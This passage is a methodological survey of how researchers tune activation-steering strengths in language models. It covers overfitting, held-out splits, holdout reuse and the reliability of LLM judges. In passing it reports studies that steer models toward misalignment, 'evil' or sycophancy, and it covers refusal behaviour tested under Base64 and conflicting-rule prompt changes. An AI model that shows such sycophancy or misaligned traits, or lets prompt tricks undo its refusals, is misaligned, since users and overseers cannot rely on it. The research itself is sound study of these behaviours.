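No setting passed the control test. All four with the difference of means preserved ability, and only one, on Gemma-7B, passed for robustness.

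The robustness results are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't include the unsteered model's score under the same changes. If a change of prompt completely cancelled the effect of steering in Llama-2-7B, the score would fall from 0.77 to 0.65, which is 84% of the original, and the setting would still pass. The worst failures mostly come from Base64, which brought every refusal score to about 0.5, the level of guessing between two options. The models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, and no steering vector could have fixed that. Gemma-7B also fell, to 0.48, but it passed because it had started at only 0.58.

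The milder prompt changes are more informative. Giving Llama-2-13B a role raised its refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86, while a conflicting rule lowered Llama-2-7B's from 0.77 to 0.63. The same steering strength can therefore produce different refusal scores when the prompt changes. But the unsteered models might have changed their answers in the same way, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the change came from steering.

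One chosen strength appears to have failed on the test examples. A third method builds the vector from the first principal component of the training differences, the direction in which they vary most. On Llama-2-7B, at the chosen strength of 20, these vectors scored below the unsteered model on seven of the eight behaviours. (Two of the eight have identical results for this model in every row, so one set may be a copying error.) The strengths tried included zero, so a rule that picks the highest calibration score should have picked zero if the calibration examples resembled the test examples. Selection bias could have contributed, but so could the selection rule, which is unclear. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so some of the vectors may have pointed away from the target.

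In the main comparison, both the normal and the changed prompts were separate from the calibration examples, so selection bias can't explain the drop from normal to changed prompts. The design can detect sensitivity to prompts, but it doesn't measure how much a score falls between calibration and testing, which is where overfitting would appear.

### How much of the failure is overfitting?

None of these studies isolates overfitting of the strength. No published study seems to have compared strengths people picked by reading outputs with strengths found by a systematic search, on prompts not used to pick either. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other questions.

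In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of activations for building a vector. One source is the end of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model answers, and another is the average over an answer that already shows the behaviour. For each source, they searched over two layers and a range of strengths, and reported the best success rate on the test questions. The same procedure inflated the winner's score in the example of 20 equally effective strengths.

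They then repeated the comparison on five random splits of the questions, choosing the settings on one part and measuring success on the other. The table shows the first approach's lead on each split, in percentage points.

| Model | Settings chosen on the test questions | Settings chosen on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 | 28.1 |

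The lead shrank by about 2 points in each model, or 8% to 9% of its size. The second set of figures is uncertain by 5 to 7 points either way, so the true drop could be zero or several times larger than 2 points. The same source still clearly works better.

The success rates may have been inflated by much more than 2 points. Both approaches were scored at their best setting, which raised their rates, but much of that increase cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute numbers may be higher than a setting chosen in advance would achieve. They also selected the layers and the strength together, so the 2-point loss can't be attributed to strength alone.

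In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), strengths chosen on one set of questions mostly held up on another when the vector was good. The researchers wanted to make Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B less likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. They used ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, tuned each strength on half of 300 philosophy questions, and fixed it before testing. All three critical roles significantly reduced agreement on all three test splits in both models. The vectors for agreeable roles were supposed to increase agreement, but on Gemma one had a significant effect on two splits, one on a single split, and one on none.

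The agreeable roles show why the test half is necessary. The tuning rule selected the strength that moved agreement furthest in the expected direction, compared with random vectors. Some strength will score highest under this rule even if the vector does nothing. The rule also did not account for whether the text had broken down, and for one role in Qwen it selected a strength that made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth".

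The successes have limits too. Between 12% and 15% of the questions in each test split had also appeared in the tuning half of another split. In Qwen, random vectors at the same strength also reduced agreement, so part of the effect may come from adding any vector at that strength. The new questions came from the same benchmark and had the same format, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of prompt, let alone when the model works as an agent.

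There is also some evidence that strength affects outputs in a similar way across sets of prompts. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers language model tutors toward particular teaching moves, repeated its sweep of strengths on a smaller set of prompts. The target moves again became more common up to moderate strengths and then declined, while relevance and fluency dropped sharply at high strengths. If this pattern holds generally, a strength well inside the good range should work more reliably on new prompts than one near the edge.

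Overfitting is likely to be worst when the tuning set is tiny. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested five strengths at each of two layers on five questions. It took the coherent combination with the highest trait score, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the average of five has a standard error of about 9 points. A change of 0.1 in strength probably alters the true score by far less, so the second search would mostly be selecting on chance differences between answers. The choice itself may do little harm, since neighbouring strengths are almost equally good, but the winning score would be inflated.

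## How can a strength be tuned on some examples and tested on others?

The standard remedy for an inflated winning score is to measure the chosen strength on examples that were not used to choose it. In most of the steering studies that try this, some information from the test examples still influences the choice.

### Three sets of examples

Suppose a researcher has 600 customer messages and wants to make a model more polite. A random split puts 200 messages in a building set, 100 in a tuning set and 300 in a test set. The researcher then takes four steps:

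1. Build the steering vector from the first set.
2. Steer the model at every candidate strength on the second set, score the answers and pick a strength.
3. Freeze that strength and everything that goes with it, including the layer, the token positions, the temperature and the scoring rules.
4. Run the frozen setting once on the third set and report the score, whatever it is.

The candidates should include α = 0, because steering sometimes makes things worse at every strength. The final test should also include the unsteered model and a random vector of the same size for comparison.

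The test set is the largest because its size determines how precise the reported number is. If the true rate is 60%, a test on 100 messages will usually give a result within 10 points of that, and a test on 300 within 5 or 6. The tuning set can be smaller because neighbouring strengths often work about equally well, in which case it hardly matters which one is chosen.

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol with three models that answer questions about pictures. They wanted the models to notice ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. For one of their two datasets, they built vectors from 900 examples, used 300 others to choose layers and strengths, and tested on 600 more. They also kept the search small by choosing one set of layers for all the models and both datasets.

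Part of their system is a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a question is ambiguous. They chose its layer by cross-validation, which means splitting the training examples into five parts, training on four, scoring on the fifth, and repeating until each part has had its turn. They tried this with activations from each of the three models. On the harder dataset, the accuracies were:

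| Source of the activations | Cross-validation, best layer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Molmo2 | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 77.2% | 78.0% |

The model with the highest tuning score came last on the test. With 600 test questions, each test score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the three models are probably equally good and Qwen3-VL's lead was probably luck. Riedler and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL because of that lead, which did no harm, and reported its accuracy as 77.2%.

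### What leaks when two sets are the same

A researcher who tunes the strength on the same prompts used to build the vector may choose too low a strength. A vector averaged from five pairs of prompts contains a fifth of each pair's difference, including incidental differences in topic and wording. Steering those same prompts pushes them partly along their own incidental differences, so the vector may look stronger than it is. With 200 pairs, each pair contributes only half a percent, and the problem mostly disappears.

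When the tuning set is also the test set, the winner's luck goes straight into the reported score.

Leaks are harder to spot when the researcher made some choices before splitting the data, such as picking the layer or the range of strengths in a "preliminary study" on all of it. Near-duplicates can also cause leaks. If a benchmark shows each question twice with the answers reordered, a random split can put one copy in the tuning set and the other in the test set.

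Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured how tuning a classifier on all the data affects its estimated error rate. They used a standard classifier with two settings to tune, on thirteen datasets. In one version, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then estimated the error rate by cross-validation. In the other, they tuned again within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on all thirteen datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on eleven.

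The difference was usually a fraction of a percentage point. On a dataset of thyroid patients, the error rate was 3.7% instead of 4.3%, and on one of breast cancer patients it was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. Differences of that size are often as large as the gaps between competing methods, so a careless protocol can change which method seems best.

### Datasets too small to split three ways

Tuning again in every round is called nested cross-validation, and it suits researchers who can't spare a separate test set. Suppose a researcher has only 60 prompts and divides them into five groups of 12. The researcher puts the first group aside, builds a vector and chooses a strength by ordinary cross-validation on the other 48, and then tests them on the 12. The researcher repeats this for each group, so every prompt is tested once, with a vector and a strength chosen without using that prompt.

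The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, which isn't quite the same as how well one strength works, because the rounds might choose different strengths, such as 4, 4, 5, 4 and 8. The 8 shows that 48 prompts are barely enough to settle the choice. To choose a strength for use, the researcher runs the tuning once more on all 60 prompts.

Nested cross-validation takes more computation than a single sweep. With ten candidate strengths and 60 prompts, it needs 2,460 outputs before the final tuning, compared with 600 for the sweep. That is practical if an LLM judge scores the outputs, but hardly anyone would read that many themselves.

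### When a test set becomes a tuning set

Suppose a researcher fixes the strength at 6 before testing and gets a disappointing test score. A strength of 7 had done almost as well on the tuning set, so the researcher tests that too, and the score improves. The researcher has now used the test set to help choose the strength, so the test score is no longer independent of that choice.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that reusing a test set, which they call a holdout, can make a useless classifier look better than chance. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label that was equally likely to be either of two values. No classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new data of this kind. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the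 label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, but only 50% on new data.

The analyst never trained on the holdout and used it only to check which features "also work there". This feels like good practice. A researcher does something similar when they keep the layers, prompts and strengths that look good on both the tuning set and the test set.

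Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a setting, and the algorithm compares its average score on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. For example, a strength that scores 62% in tuning and 60% on the holdout would come back as 62%. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree, which gives very little to overfit to. (The threshold itself also has some noise added.)

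The method is a poor match for most steering studies because its guarantee needs so much data. Answering 20 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, takes about 1.1 million holdout examples by the formula Dwork and colleagues prove. They say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with much looser ones, but steering studies typically test on a few hundred prompts. Collecting a new test set after each round of changes is usually easier, since new prompts take little work to produce. Researchers who can't get more prompts should at least report how many times they used the test set.

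### The Eiffel Tower experiment

An attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model shows most of these issues. The researchers wanted to make Llama 3.1 8B talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower. They found one clear feature for the tower at layer 15, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77, and first tried different strengths by hand.

On the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 worked well and the model presented itself as a large metal structure, while a strength of 11 produced repetitive gibberish. But on a prompt asking for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 made the model bring up the Eiffel Tower. Someone who had read the outputs for only one of these prompts would have chosen a strength that failed on the other.

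The researchers took about 800 instructions from a public benchmark and split them at random, half for tuning and half for the final evaluation. They tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. An LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score with a maximum of 2. The best strength was roughly 9.5, about twice the feature's highest activation and between the two values that had looked right by hand. They then evaluated that strength on 400 prompts.

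| | Mentions the tower | Follows the instruction | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strength, 50 tuning prompts | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Same strength, 400 evaluation prompts | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The combined score hardly changed. One reason to expect little shrinkage is that only a few intermediate strengths could score highest by luck. At low strengths the model never mentions the tower, and at high strengths it writes nonsense, so both ends score close to zero. The researchers also used the same prompts at every strength and scored 50 answers for each. If the combined scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 and three neighbouring strengths are equally good, the chosen strength's score should be too high by only about 0.05.

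That is less than the random error in a 50-prompt average, so the result doesn't rule out inflation. The three ratings also moved by more than the total did, because their changes happened to cancel out. The evaluation allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, twice the limit in the sweep, which gave the model more room to mention the tower and to start repeating itself.

A search over more settings can overfit more easily. Cawley and Talbot tuned three settings at once on simulated datasets of 64 examples. The error on the tuning data kept falling as the search went on, but the true error stopped improving after 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. The Eiffel Tower researchers later searched over eight strengths at once, one for each of eight related features. They fitted a smooth curve to the noisy scores and regularly retested the best point on the curve, so a single lucky score couldn't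 determine the choice. Steering eight features was only marginally better than steering one.

The evaluation's main finding holds regardless of what happened in tuning. Instructing the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer scored 1.67, almost four times as much as steering.

The scores for the improved versions are less reliable because the researchers had, in effect, used the evaluation half as a second tuning set. After the evaluation, they compared clamping with addition on "the same set of prompts", with the same 512-token limit, and kept clamping because the model mentioned the tower more. They then lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and added a penalty for repeated words, again because the scores improved, probably on the same prompts. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, because picking the better of two equal options on 400 prompts adds less than 0.02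 to the score. The researchers could have made these choices on the tuning half instead, since it contained about 400 prompts and the first sweep had needed only 50.

### A sycophancy study with random vectors

Kelkar and colleagues split their data more strictly. They used ready-made role vectors to make two models agree less with users' opinions. Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, so they asked each philosophy question in both answer orders, and they kept both versions in the same half of the split. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions in other datasets.

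They tried eight non-zero strengths per model, from −5,000 to 5,000 in Gemma and from −500 to 500 in Qwen. They set these ranges by hand after seeing where the models broke down, so the choice still depended partly on inspection.

The tuning rule measured each vector's effect against the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength, so changes that any vector of that strength would cause did not count. The tuning was repeated with five random seeds, and the strength selected most often was used for all three test splits.

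Their score is the logarithm of the agreeing answer's probability minus that of the disagreeing answer. The table shows how much steering changed it.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Purpose-built sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Ten random vectors, average and standard deviation | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

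For each vector and split, they compared every question's score with and without steering, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the decreases outweigh the increases. To account for testing many vectors, they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With the 11 vectors tested on Gemma, the smallest uncorrected p-value had to be below about 0.0045 to pass. The purpose-built vector passed on every split in both models, as did the three roles.

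These tests show that steering reduced agreement, but a random vector could pass them too. Comparing the role vectors with random vectors is more informative. In Gemma, the effects of all three role vectors were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average, but in Qwen they were only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it. If the effects of random vectors follow a bell curve, about one in seven would reduce agreement in Qwen at least as much as the Judge vector did. So the evidence that the direction matters is good for Gemma and weak for Qwen, although the p-values look equally convincing.

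Between 12% and 15% of the test questions were also used for tuning, so they could have influenced the shared strength. Kelkar and colleagues didn't measure the effect, but it is probably slight. If 13% of the test questions come from the tuning set, the test score is inflated by at most about 13% as much as the tuning score. The three splits also aren't independent confirmations, because three sets of 150 questions drawn from 300 must overlap.

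Combining five tuning runs can cause a different bias, which Cawley and Talbot found in a similar shortcut. Researchers had been tuning on the first five splits of a dataset and using the median setting for all the others. The median of five runs is usually a better setting than the result of one, so error rates looked better even in a simulation where no test example had appeared in tuning. Someone who tunes a role vector once should therefore expect slightly worse results than Kelkar and colleagues got.

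Splitting examples into tuning and test sets doesn't prevent researchers from choosing which results to feature. Kelkar and colleagues left four of their 11 vectors out of the main analysis after running the full experiment, though they report all four in an appendix and give their reasons. Two of these vectors, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced agreement in Gemma when added but in Qwen when subtracted, which weakens the claim that steering toward a critical role makes a model less agreeable.

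### A split within the training data

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) did all their tuning on the training half of the data. They steered three small models toward the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, as measured by the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models chose between two actions in 600 everyday dilemmas, and their answers placed each model on a two-dimensional map of cultural values.

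Dang and colleagues set aside half of the dilemmas for testing. They used 180 of the other 300 to build a preliminary vector and the remaining 120 to find the strength that brought the model closest to the target country. They then rebuilt the vector from all 300, keeping the strength fixed, so that the tuning data also contributed to the final vector. This carries a small risk because the strength was chosen for a slightly different vector, but Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 200 or more examples are nearly identical.

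Dang and colleagues made two choices that did not follow this scheme. They picked the layers using all 300 training dilemmas, including the 120 meant for tuning. They also capped the search at a strength of 0.6, partly because the models' positions stopped moving at about that point, which they seem to have seen on the test dilemmas. Probably neither choice mattered much, and the tuning did not otherwise use the test questions.

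Combining steering with a prompt that described a typical person from the country brought the models significantly closer to the target in 22 of 24 cases. Both failures were Gemma steered toward Denmark. Gemma was 2.14 units from Denmark on the map without intervention, and 1.19 with the prompt alone. Adding a vector at the tuned strength of 0.06 left it 1.63 units away. A second vector, built with the prompt in place and added at a tuned strength of 0.54, left it 2.09 units away.

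The search had included a strength of zero, which is the same as using the prompt alone, so steering must have scored better than no steering on the 120 tuning dilemmas. It then scored worse on the 300 test dilemmas. The map position depends on ten survey questions, with only about 12 tuning dilemmas for each, so the tuned strengths may well have been fitted to noise. The test scores are uncertain too, and chance could explain some of the gap. A study that reported tuning scores instead of test scores would have counted these two cases as successes.

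### What a clean split cannot repair

A held-out test repeats the same measurement on new examples, so it also repeats any mistake in the measurement. Riedler and colleagues tuned on ambiguous questions only, and chose the strength that produced the most clarifying questions or multiple answers. On the test set, prompting plus steering produced these responses for 86% of ambiguous questions, as intended, but also for 66% of unambiguous ones, where a direct answer would have been better. A test set containing only ambiguous questions, like the tuning set, would have missed this problem.

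To solve this, they used the classifier to choose whether to steer toward the behaviour or away from it. This lowered the rate on unambiguous questions to 17%, but had the drawback of also lowering it on ambiguous ones, to 74%.

The score in the sycophancy study has a different weakness, because the probability of an answer can change a lot without changing the model's answer. In Qwen, the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered the score by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70, but Skeptic reduced the share of agreeing answers by 18.1 percentage points and Judge by only 4.4. In one example, Gemma steered toward Skeptic told the user "I must respectfully disagree", but its multiple-choice answer to the same question didn't change. A strength tuned on one of these measures could therefore be wrong for another.

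A random split also makes the test examples resemble the tuning examples, which is a drawback if people will use the model for something else. Dang and colleagues found that one vector could shift Qwen's answers in opposite directions in workplace and legal dilemmas, and that the two shifts partly cancelled out in the average. A test set with the same mix of topics would reproduce that average, so a law firm relying on it would get the wrong strength. The firm would get a better test by leaving all legal dilemmas out when building the vector and tuning its strength, then testing the chosen strength, without changing it, on those dilemmas alone.

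## Can automated scoring replace the reader?

An LLM judge can score 10,000 steered outputs for a few dollars, so a researcher no longer has to base the choice of strength on the few that one person can read. But people still write the judge's instructions and decide how to use its scores to choose a strength. Two reasonable rules can lead to different strengths from the same outputs.

### Three ratings and their harmonic mean

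*AxBench* introduced a scoring scheme that many later papers copied. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers steered the model at 14 strengths on ten instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of ratings by the sum of their reciprocals and is zero if any rating is zero. They chose the strength with the highest average score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

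| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The top row describes a good answer that never mentions the concept, which is what the model writes without steering. It has a higher ordinary mean than an answer with modest scores on every measure. A search using the ordinary mean could therefore choose a steering strength that has no effect, which the harmonic mean prevents.

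The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half the answers at some strength score 0, 2, 2 and the other half are gibberish about the concept, scoring 2, 0, 0. Each rating averages 1, so the harmonic mean of those averages is also 1, even though every answer scores 0 on at least one rating. Taking the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, then averaging across answers, gives 0.

The researchers arrived at three separate prompts through trial and error. When they asked for one overall rating, the judge usually didn't lower it for a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments of related words. Asking the judge for an explanation before the number also improved the ratings considerably.

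The ratings are so coarse that an answer's combined score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239, so at least three-quarters of their answers must have scored zero. With so many zeros and only five answers per strength, one answer that scores well by chance can determine which of the 14 strengths is chosen. Using held-out instructions for the final score keeps that chance result from inflating it, but doesn't correct a poor choice of strength. Prompting averaged 0.894, and part of its lead may come from having no strength to choose.

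None of the three ratings measures factual accuracy. The prompts tell the judge to ignore informativeness when rating relevance and to consider only fluency when rating fluency. A steered summary with an invented happy event, like those Braun and colleagues found, could therefore get full marks.

### Putting a limit on the damage

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses the strongest steering that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%. It compares features that might make GPT-4o misaligned, meaning that the model shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Features differ in how much strength they need, so comparing them at the same strength would arbitrarily favour some of them. With the 10% limit, they are compared at a similar level of damage to coherence.

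A weaker setting can be more effective than the strongest one permitted. Suppose 52% of answers show the trait at α = 4, with 3% incoherent, and 47% show it at α = 6, with 9% incoherent. OpenAI's rule selects 6. The two-step rule of Taimeskhanov and colleagues would select 4, because among strengths below the point of clear degeneration, it picks the one that expresses the concept most within a quality budget. The two rules agree whenever the trait keeps rising up to the limit.

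Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose cross-entropy as the measure of quality. Researchers can measure it precisely on a large body of text without a judge, but it is only loosely related to how good the model's answers are.

A limit on incoherence is also easy to pass by luck. If a researcher reads or scores 50 outputs at each strength, a setting with a true incoherence rate of 15% will pass a 10% limit about 22% of the time. With 200 outputs, this falls to about 3%. Because OpenAI's rule takes the strongest setting that passes, lucky passes push the choice upward. The choice also depends on how incoherence is defined. OpenAI's rubric counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and a rubric that accepted them would have allowed stronger steering.

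Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared methods at the same coherence. For each method, they searched for the α that gave a target coherence, halving the range at each step. Suppose the target is 80 out of 100, and coherence is 90 at α = 2 and 60 at α = 4. The search next tries α = 3, which gives 76, and then α = 2.5, which gives 84. The target is halfway between 76 and 84, so if the trait scores at those two values of α are 70 and 50, the method gets a trait score of 60. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as α rises, and a noisy measurement can send it into the wrong half of the range.

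They used two targets, a fixed coherence of 80 and whatever coherence prompting achieved. The second was evidently stricter, since every vector scored lower there. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination:

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations | 71.6 | 48.8 |
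| Vector trained to make steered answers likely | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

The order of the three vectors reverses. A paper that reported only the left column could recommend the difference of means, which scores 74.8 there against prompting's 71.6. But at equal coherence, the difference of means gets less than half of prompting's score. Someone still has to choose the target, and on this model that choice determines which method ranks first.

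Two methods with the same average coherence score may damage the outputs in different ways. An average of 80 could mean that every answer is a little clumsy, or that a fifth of them are gibberish and the rest are perfect.

### What happens to the broken outputs

Suppose a researcher generates 100 outputs at a weak setting and 100 at a strong one.

| | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
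| Coherent outputs | 95 | 40 |
| Coherent outputs that show the behaviour | 19 | 16 |
| Share of coherent outputs | 20% | 40% |
| Share of all outputs | 19% | 16% |

The strong setting looks twice as effective as the weak one if the researcher drops the incoherent outputs before scoring, but slightly worse if they all stay in. A user who sends 100 requests to each setting gets the behaviour 19 times from the weak one and 16 times from the strong one, which also returns 60 broken answers.

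In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how strongly they had to steer each of several hundred features to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Before computing the rate, they removed outputs that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were assigned an extremely low probability by the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the outputs.

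A filter like this can create an effect by itself. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 40 of 100 requests, and steering garbles 24 of the other 60 answers without producing any new refusals. Once the filter removes the garbled answers, the refusal rate is 40 out of 76, or 53%, and the feature passes the ten-point test. Whether this happened in the study depends on which outputs broke, which can't be determined from the 24% average. Khan and colleagues limited the problem by excluding from their main analysis a layer where the text had collapsed across the range.

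*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* measures misalignment as the percentage of all prompts that produce an answer that is both harmful and scored above 50 for coherence. This percentage rose at low steering strengths and fell at higher ones as the text broke down. In one experiment, only 4 of 313 responses were still coherent at α = 5, so the percentage could not have exceeded 1.3% even if all four were harmful. Someone who saw only that figure might think the model had become safe again.

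Counting all the outputs is the better default for choosing a strength, because broken text is one drawback of a high strength. But a low score could mean either that the model behaves normally or that it writes nonsense. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by having its judge sort outputs into three groups: normal, related to the concept, and corrupted. A reader can calculate either percentage from the three counts.

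### How closely judges agree with people

That judge, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, matched human labels 94% of the time. The categories are easy to tell apart, which probably helped. Judges do worse on questions of degree.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings with those of two human annotators on 100 steered texts from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. The model agreed with the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency, which was rated on five levels. For texts in the middle of the fluency scale, agreement dropped to 55%. This is a problem for tuning α, because the strengths that are hard to choose between mostly produce text in that middle range.

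In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, three people compared 200 steered outputs with unsteered ones and said whether the steered output showed the target reasoning strategy more clearly. The automated judge agreed with them 82% of the time. Agreement ranged from 75% to 85% across strategies, a difference of only four outputs out of the 40 for each strategy.

People don't always agree with one another either. Yang and colleagues, who used the same ratings and judge as *AxBench*, cite that paper's check of the judge against five people, who each rated 30 steered texts. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.57. But two raters who correlate at 0.57 share only about a third of their variation. A newer judge might be better than GPT-4o-mini, but that would be hard to prove with ratings this noisy.

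Other checks are smaller. *MetaSteer* (2026) had one person rate 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement. It also points out that steering research often uses the same model to generate and evaluate the outputs. In OpenAI's persona study, for example, GPT-4o graded the answers of steered GPT-4o.

Disagreement on single outputs matters less when a researcher only needs averages. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) had two models, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, judge in 7,200 comparisons whether the steered or the unsteered answer was better, or whether they tied. The two judges agreed only 59.2% of the time, when chance would produce about 33%. Cohen's κ, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.393. But their scores for the paper's main method were almost identical, at +15.25% and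 +15.42%.

The two judges didn't always agree. They scored one simpler method at +1.50% and +8.08%, so the choice of judge decided whether it looked useless or moderately good. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching to a model from another company. A researcher who uses one judge with one prompt could therefore have got different results with another choice, and the usual error bars don't include that variation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own confidence intervals cover the choice of concepts but not the uncertainty in judging.

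### Tuning to the judge's mistakes

Random judging errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of outputs, but errors that become more common as α rises do not, and a search for the highest score will favour the strengths that produce them.

Suppose 40% of outputs truly show a trait at both α = 4 and α = 8. The judge correctly passes all of these, but it also wrongly passes 5% of the others at α = 4 and 25% at α = 8, where stray words associated with the trait turn up more often. The measured rates are 43% and 55%, so the search picks α = 8. Scoring more outputs will make this wrong answer look more certain, and a fresh test set scored by the same judge will repeat the error.

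Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran into an error of this kind while steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil. The judge's scores rose early, dipped, and rose again, contrary to their theory. They read the responses and found that the early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had labeled evil. Anyone tuning within that range would have chosen a strength that made the model gloomy. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to include examples of what should not count as evil, such as grief, regret and decorative darkness, and the early rise shrank substantially. They doubt that replacing yes-or-no labels with a finer scale would have been enough, because the same judge would probably still rate gloomy text as somewhat evil.

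A prompt that counts any linked word, as their original one did, also favours long answers. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a linked word by accident, an answer of 5 sentences passes 23% of the time and one of 20 sentences passes 64% of the time. Ong and colleagues found that steering often changes length as a side effect, so a vector could raise the concept score just by making the model wordier. Cutting every answer at the same length removes most of this problem, but anything after the cut goes unscored. *AxBench* stops at 128 tokens, so an answer that starts repeating itself after that keeps its fluency rating.

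Simple scorers also miss cases. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which found only 57.5% of the real refusals and tended to miss the softer ones. At that rate, a measured rise of ten points corresponds to a true rise of about 17. This conversion works only if steering doesn't change how the model phrases its refusals. A vector that turned soft refusals into blunt ones would raise the measured rate even if the model refused as often as before.

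Using several different scorers makes such errors easier to spot. *Genesis Steering* (2026) used an LLM judge to label steered responses as refusals or non-refusals, then compared its labels with those of a separate classifier and a search for typical refusal phrases. Cohen's κ with the judge was 0.72 to 0.76 for the classifier and 0.68 to 0.70 for the phrase search. The agreement is respectable, but no person took part in the comparison, and all three scorers can make the same mistake. The responses on which they disagree are a good place for a person to start reading.

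### Totals that hide a change

A combined score can look right while the intervention does something other than what the researcher intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 comparison of steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models, found this with vectors meant to reduce social bias. The vectors suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, and aggregate metrics hid the difference. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning crowds the activations into fewer directions, so steering against one behaviour also affects others.

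An invented example shows how a total could hide this. Without steering, a model gives 48 stereotyped answers, 32 fair ones and 20 that are off topic. With steering, it gives 57, 38 and 5. The vector has made the model stay on topic more often, but the ratio of stereotyped to fair answers is still three to two. A score that counts only fair answers would rise from 32 to 38, which would look like success.

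The Eiffel Tower experiment had a milder case, in which the combined score stayed at about 0.45 while all three of its component ratings changed. Publishing the separate ratings takes no extra work and would let readers see both problems.

### Letting the strength vary with the input

Several recent methods calculate the strength separately for each input, or even each token. This sounds like a way to avoid choosing α altogether.

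Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from neutral text. Its output is a gate g between 0 and 1, and for a simple steering vector the formula becomes

h ← h + gαv

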